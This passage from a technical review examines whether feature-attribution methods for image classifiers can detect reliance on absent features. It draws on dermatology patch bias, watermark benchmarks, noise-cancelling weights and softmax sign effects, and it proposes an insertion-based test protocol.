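Hesse and colleagues conclude that using both penalties removes the bias, because the resulting network and one trained on images without patches both have an accuracy of 0.81 on the set without bias. That set contains no patches, so the comparison cannot support so strong a conclusion. They also chose λ to give the best accuracy on unbiased data, which may have helped the penalised networks reach 0.81. With both penalties, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without patches but only 43% of those with patches, so the patch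 still had a large effect, and the network may still rely somewhat on its absence.

### Tests by other researchers

Independent experiments confirm that networks trained on this archive react strongly to the patches. Nauta and colleagues pasted real patches from benign images into 361 malignant ones, excluding cases where the patch covered the lesion. The share of malignant lesions that their network recognised fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same areas with artificial skin caused no similar fall, so the patches were responsible.

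Nauta and colleagues measured the probability of "malignant", which falls if the patch lowers the malignant score or raises the benign score, so their results do not show which score changed. Their experiment replicates the reliance on the patch, but not the more specific finding that the malignant score encodes the patch's absence. Hesse and colleagues' earlier insertion test supports that finding, because inserting the patch lowered the malignant output itself.

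Nauta and colleagues also provide a comparison that helps to interpret the 0.43. They replaced the patches in the training images with artificial skin and retrained the network, so that it could not learn to connect patches with benign lesions. When they pasted patches into malignant images, its success rate still fell from 0.839 to 0.512. They suggest that the patches were unlike anything in the training data and made the predictions unreliable. The same could be true of Hesse and colleagues' network, whose training data included no malignant lesions with patches.

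Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, found that networks trained without coloured patches were much less sensitive to them than networks trained on biased data, so unfamiliar patches do not always disturb a network. They gradually blended five patches into each of ten malignant images and measured the average change in the output per step. For a small ResNet, the change was 0.00531 after training on biased data and 0.00061 after training on data without patches. The three other architectures showed the same contrast. One of them, a vision transformer, had changes of 0.00208 and 0.00016.

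A difference in training may explain why the two studies disagree. Penzel and Denzler found that networks with their original ImageNet weights reacted more to the patches than networks they had then trained on lesions without patches, perhaps because colours help in recognising everyday objects. Nauta and colleagues kept the ImageNet weights in all but the final classification layers, so their retrained network may still have had this sensitivity to colour. Hesse and colleagues report the accuracy of their network trained without bias only on images without patches. Measuring how much of the fall from 0.88 to 0.43 comes from reliance on absence would require testing that network on malignant images with patches added.

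## Whether the scores pass tests with a known answer

Pasting a coloured patch into a photograph shows how a network responds to the patch, but not whether an attribution score would have predicted that response. To check the scores, researchers need a network whose important features they already know and, for absent features, a test that can detect an absence.

### Why deletion tests cannot check absence

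A common test of attribution deletes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. In the two-feature network, y = ReLU(p) − 2 ReLU(q − 0.5), deleting p from (1, 0) lowers the output from 1 to 0. Deleting q changes nothing, because q is already 0. A method that correctly gives q a score of 1 would therefore do worse in this test than one that gives it 0. In a photograph of a setter, the area where a spaniel's snout would go contains the setter's own snout, so deleting that area tests a different feature.

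The standard insertion test has the same limitation. It starts with a blank image and restores the original's pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, so it never adds a snout that the original lacked.

Deletion tests can also be wrong about features that are present. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that computes "A or B" on an input with both features. Deleting only one of them has no effect because the other is enough, so the deleted feature appears useless.

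Altered images can also be unlike anything in the training data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters. They set the weights of an image classifier by hand, so they knew which pixels its output depended on. The network counts the pixels of several colours and predicts the most common colour. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the known answer and compared this ranking with those from the usual insertion and deletion tests. The rank correlations were 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47. A pasted snout can be unfamiliar in the same way, so a test for absence should insert something the network has seen in training.

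Some researchers train a new network on the altered images so that they are not unfamiliar to it. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* shows that this can also mislead. When the 90% of pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients scores were removed, a retrained network still classified 97.0% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 78.6% after random removal. This makes Integrated Gradients appear worse than random selection. The paper attributes the result to pixels with negative scores, which remain in the image and still carry information about the digit. When only the 10% of pixels with the highest scores were kept, accuracy was 99.0%, so the same method passed. Retraining does not help with absent features, because there is still nothing to remove.

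A test for absence has to add the missing feature or use a network that is certain to depend on it. The benchmark *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. It includes a hand-built network whose output depends on a feature being zero. The paper compares this network to a model that predicts heart disease, where a heart rate of 0 means that the heart has stopped. An attribution method should give the zero a nonzero score, but a method that uses zero as its reference would fail this test even if it worked as intended.

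*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that attribution identified inserted features inside a language model much better than removed ones. The test used 100 pairs of inputs that differed by one small edit, and measured how well attribution distinguished the edited features from random distractors. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that an edited feature scores higher than a distractor, so 0.5 is chance. The best method reached 0.79 for inserted features but only 0.52 for removed ones. The model's output moved in the expected direction in 70% of insertions and 77% of removals, so a weaker response to removals does not explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that removed features are inactive in the edited input and so have little activity to score.

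### Forcing a network to use a known feature

A network may not use a feature planted in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Anyone who expected the heatmap to highlight the central objects would have wrongly blamed the attribution method when it didn't.

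Zhou and colleagues dealt with this problem by making everything except the planted feature useless for classification. Their motivating example was a network that detects cancer in X-rays, some of which carry a small watermark from a specialist cancer centre. The network could learn to look for the watermark instead of the disease. They created a similar situation with a known answer from photographs of birds, in four steps.

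1. Take photographs of two similar species and keep each label with probability r, or else switch it to the other species. With r = 0.5, the bird carries no information about the new label.
2. Alter every image whose new label is "positive", for instance by adding a watermark, and leave the "negative" images unchanged.
3. Train a network on the result. Without using the alteration, its expected accuracy is at most the larger of r and 1 − r, which is 50% when r = 0.5.
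4. Compute attributions and measure what share of them falls in the region of the alteration.

High accuracy is then very strong evidence that the network uses the alteration. With 200 test images, the probability of getting at least 95% right by guessing is less than 10⁻⁴³.

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 new photographs of each species and used five alterations: blurring the edges of the picture, dimming its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and adding a watermark. The watermark was the letters "IMG" and four random digits, placed at random inside a fixed rectangle. They trained 100 ResNet-34 image classifiers, each on a random pair of species and a random alteration, and kept the roughly 70% with accuracy above 95%.

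They then tested five attribution methods. Besides the plain gradient and LIME, these were SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; GradCAM, which uses activations in a late layer; and a gradient-based version of SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. If sᵢ is the score of pixel i, the share of attribution in a region F is

share(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

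The region's share of the attribution should be close to 100%, since the region contains the only useful information. In a random heatmap, its share would equal the fraction of the image it covers.

| Method | Alteration | Average share of attribution | Average share of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | All five | 69% | 40% |
| SHAP | Watermark | 82% | 31% |
| SHAP | Blurring | 47% | 36% |
| All five methods | Watermark | 56% | 31% |
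| All five methods | Blurring | 45% | 36% |

SHAP did best overall, and LIME did worst, with an average share of 49%. No method was consistently close to 100%. For blurring, the average share was only nine percentage points above that of a random heatmap, although blurring was almost the only information these networks could use.

### The joint effective region

To calculate these shares, Zhou and colleagues had to decide which pixels to count on an unaltered image. They call the pixels that an alteration changes its effective region. On every image, altered or not, they count the pixels in the joint effective region, which is the union of the effective regions of all the alterations in the data.

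They explain the reason with a dataset in which every image has a watermark, at the top for the positive class and at the bottom for the negative class. Let t be 1 if there is a watermark at the top, and b be 1 if there is one at the bottom. Every image has t + b = 1, so these two scores for the negative class are equal on all the data:

b

1 − t

A network can classify every image correctly by computing b, which uses the presence of the bottom watermark, or 1 − t, which uses the absence of the top watermark. On a negative image, the correct heatmap highlights the bottom edge for a network that computes b and the empty top edge for one that computes 1 − t.

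Two earlier benchmarks counted only the region altered for the image's own class. They would have counted only the bottom edge as correct in both cases, and could have rejected a correct explanation of 1 − t. A similar problem can arise with time series. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) tests whether high scores recover the positions of features planted in artificial time series. If a class differed from the others only by lacking a feature, its images or series would contain no such positions to recover.

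The joint region prevents these false rejections, but a wrong explanation can still pass. If the network computes 1 − t, a heatmap that highlights the bottom watermark passes because it falls inside the joint region. The share also uses absolute values, so it cannot show whether a method gets the sign right. A high share is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation of an absence.

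### Why presence was easier to detect

Across methods and alterations, the average share was 59% on altered images and 56% on unaltered ones. Zhou and colleagues also report that methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. They suggest that the network checks for the watermark and otherwise predicts the negative class by default. They add that methods such as LIME, which alter the image, can easily hide a watermark but can hardly create a missing one.

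A small model shows how a default prediction affects attribution. Let w be 1 if the image has a watermark and 0 if it does not, and let the positive score minus the negative score be

d = w − 0.5

On a marked image, d is 0.5 and gradient times input gives w a score of 1. On an unmarked image, d is −0.5, but w gets a score of 0 because the bias alone produces the negative prediction. If half the reference inputs have watermarks, averaging over those inputs gives w a score of −0.5 on the unmarked image, which accounts for the whole prediction. Zhou and colleagues used all 200 test images as the background for SHAP, and about half of them would have been altered. This may be one reason SHAP did best.

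The difference between 59% and 56% is small, and the region contains parts of the bird and its surroundings, which a method may highlight for other reasons. A further experiment gives clearer evidence of the asymmetry. Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks with r between 0.5 and 1, with the bird more informative at higher r. They calculated from Shapley values that, for a perfect classifier, the altered region should receive a share of at least 1.5 − r, which is 100% at r = 0.5 and 70% at r = 0.8. With watermarks, the plain gradient's shares followed this range on marked images but not on unmarked ones.

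### Conspicuous marks without information

Attribution methods may also highlight watermarks because they are conspicuous. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with images of cats and dogs, the methods highlighted watermarked areas whether or not the watermark had been informative in training. Zhou and colleagues did not include an equally conspicuous but uninformative watermark for comparison, so some of the 82% for SHAP may reflect the watermark's appearance. Zhou and colleagues also found that SHAP gave larger watermarks a greater share, although the networks depended just as much on small ones.

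Clark and colleagues' networks did learn different things. In the informative version of the data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. A network trained on these images had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar images, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. A network trained on images where the watermark was equally common had an AUROC of 0.89 on both kinds of test data. The heatmaps of the two networks barely reflected this difference.

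The results for images without watermarks are more relevant to absence. When the watermark always appears in the same place, its absence is as informative as its presence, since 80% of unmarked images show cats. If attribution reflected this information, the area where the watermark would have been should also have received more attribution than the rest of the image. It received about the same amount, even in the network that had learned to use the watermark.

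The colour coding also affected the results. Clark and colleagues reversed it, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. The pictures and the accuracy were essentially the same, but for the networks trained with watermarks, Integrated Gradients now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. The basic relevance rule reversed in the same way, while the deconvnet and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermarked area more. An edge detector, which uses no information about the network, also produced maps similar to the attributions.

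These findings come from one type of convolutional network and the default settings of each method. High attribution for an uninformative watermark is also not always a mistake, because a network may react to something that doesn't help with its task. For example, the AUROC of the network trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images of each class had a watermark. Even so, a highlighted region is weak evidence that the network learned to use it, and an area of average attribution is weak evidence that the network ignores what is missing there. Testing either conclusion requires changing the region and running the network again.

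### Weights that cancel noise

A correct negative score can still mislead a reader who takes it as evidence against the class. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) explain in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* that a network may need a negative weight on one input to remove noise from another.

Suppose that a setter's snout brightens one patch of a photograph by s, and that the lighting in the room adds n to this patch and to a patch of wall beside it:

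x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The lighting has nothing to do with the breed. A linear unit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ that should output s, whatever the lighting, has to meet two conditions. The weight w₁ must be 1, so that the snout counts in full, and w₁ + w₂ must be 0, so that the lighting cancels. The unit is therefore

y = x₁ − x₂

With s = 1 and n = 0.5, the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5, and gradient times input gives them scores of 1.5 and −0.5. The wall gets a negative score, but a bright wall is no less common behind setters than behind other dogs. The network uses the wall only to estimate how much of the first patch's brightness comes from the lamp.

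The negative score describes the unit accurately. Brightening the wall alone would lower y, so the unit meets Hesse and colleagues' definition of an encoded absence. An insertion test would confirm this, because pasting in a brighter wall would produce the predicted fall. But neither the score nor the test can show whether the feature is evidence about the class. That requires checking whether the feature by itself is more common in some classes than in others. A spaniel's snout clearly is, but the red and blue pixels in the green-pixel network are not.

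Kindermans and colleagues proposed replacing the weights with the directions in which the inputs vary with the unit's output. In the example, x₁ rises by 1 when y rises by 1, while x₂ does not change on average, so the wall gets no relevance. They tried a version of this rule on handwritten digits with added noise. Both the new rule and a saliency map marked the gaps at the top and bottom of a 4, where extra strokes would turn it into a 9 or an 8. This suggests that attribution can sometimes point to a missing stroke, but the evidence is only a few pictures.

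Noise cancelling could in principle explain the attribution to uninformative watermarks, since a network might subtract a translucent watermark to recover the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues considered this explanation. If it were right, the watermark should receive more attribution in networks trained with uninformative watermarks than in networks trained without any, but they found the opposite.

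### Sign errors after the softmax

As noted earlier, a feature can raise a class score and still lower the probability of that class after the softmax. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* gives the exact condition. Let a feature add ξ_y to the score of class y and ξ_k to the score of each other class k. The feature is a "weak positive contributor" to y if

1 < exp(ξ_y) < Σ πₖ exp(ξₖ)

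where the sum runs over the other classes, and πₖ is the probability of class k without the feature, given that the class is not y. The left inequality means that the feature raises the score of y. The right one means that it raises the competing scores by more, on a weighted average of exponentials, and the probability of y therefore falls.

The sign can thus depend on which other classes are plausible. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the setter score, 2 to the spaniel score and nothing to the teapot score. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(2) about 7.39, the outcome depends on how likely a spaniel is compared with a teapot:

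- If the two are equally likely, the average is 0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.19, which is more than 2.72, so the feature lowers the probability of "setter".
- If a spaniel has a weight of only 0.2, the average is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.28, so the same feature raises it.

The feature raises the setter score by the same amount in both cases, but an insertion test that measured only the probability would not show this.

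Methods can also get the sign wrong when the correct sign is known. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network, each class score counts the pixels of one colour, and the softmax makes the other colours count against that class. They tested DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels when signs were ignored, but it failed the separate tests for positive and negative pixels. It sometimes gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colours. Non-target attribution relies on negative signs, so sign errors matter more for absence claims than for finding an object.

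### A test for absence claims

Sarpong and Commey's survey summarises a protocol that Bastings and colleagues proposed for text classifiers. Researchers plant a known shortcut word in the data, verify that the trained model uses it, and then check whether attribution ranks it near the top. An absent word does not appear in the ranking, so a test for absence also requires inserting the word.

1. **Plant.** Relabel the photographs at random as class A or class B. Put a mark on every B image and on no A image. Put a different but equally conspicuous mark, the decoy, on half the images of each class.
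2. **Train.** Keep the network only if its accuracy is close to 100%, which it can reach only by using the mark.
3. **Explain.** For each A image, record how far the attribution method predicts that A's score would fall if the mark were added. Make the same prediction for the decoy on images without it.
4. **Insert.** Add each mark separately and measure the actual change in A's class score, before the softmax.
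5. **Compare.** Check the predicted drop against the measured drop for each image, including its sign and size.

Because the labels are random, an A image with the mark added looks just like a B image from the training data, so the result does not depend on how the network reacts to unfamiliar pictures. The decoy tests whether a method predicts a drop just because something is conspicuous. If adding the mark raises only B's score, the correct prediction is no change in A's score.

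The experimenter should also fix the reference input before seeing the results. In Zhang and colleagues' network, Integrated Gradients passed the test when the reference was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was black.

Three of the small networks from earlier sections illustrate the comparison. The input is a setter, with p = 1 and the other features at 0, and the insertion adds only q. When attribution is run on a spaniel, the predicted drop is the negative of q's score. In the last network, the spaniel also has r = 1.

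| | ReLU(p) − 2 ReLU(q − 0.5) | 3 ReLU(p − q) | p − ReLU(q + r − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured drop | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient times input on the setter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input on the spaniel | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients on the spaniel, zero reference | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients on the setter, spaniel reference | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

No method predicts the drop correctly for all three networks. Gradient times input on the setter is right only when the absence makes no difference, and both versions of Integrated Gradients are right only for the first network. With the spaniel as the reference, Integrated Gradients predicts half the true drop in the second network and predicts a drop in the third, where there is none. A correction factor fitted to one network would therefore give wrong predictions for another.
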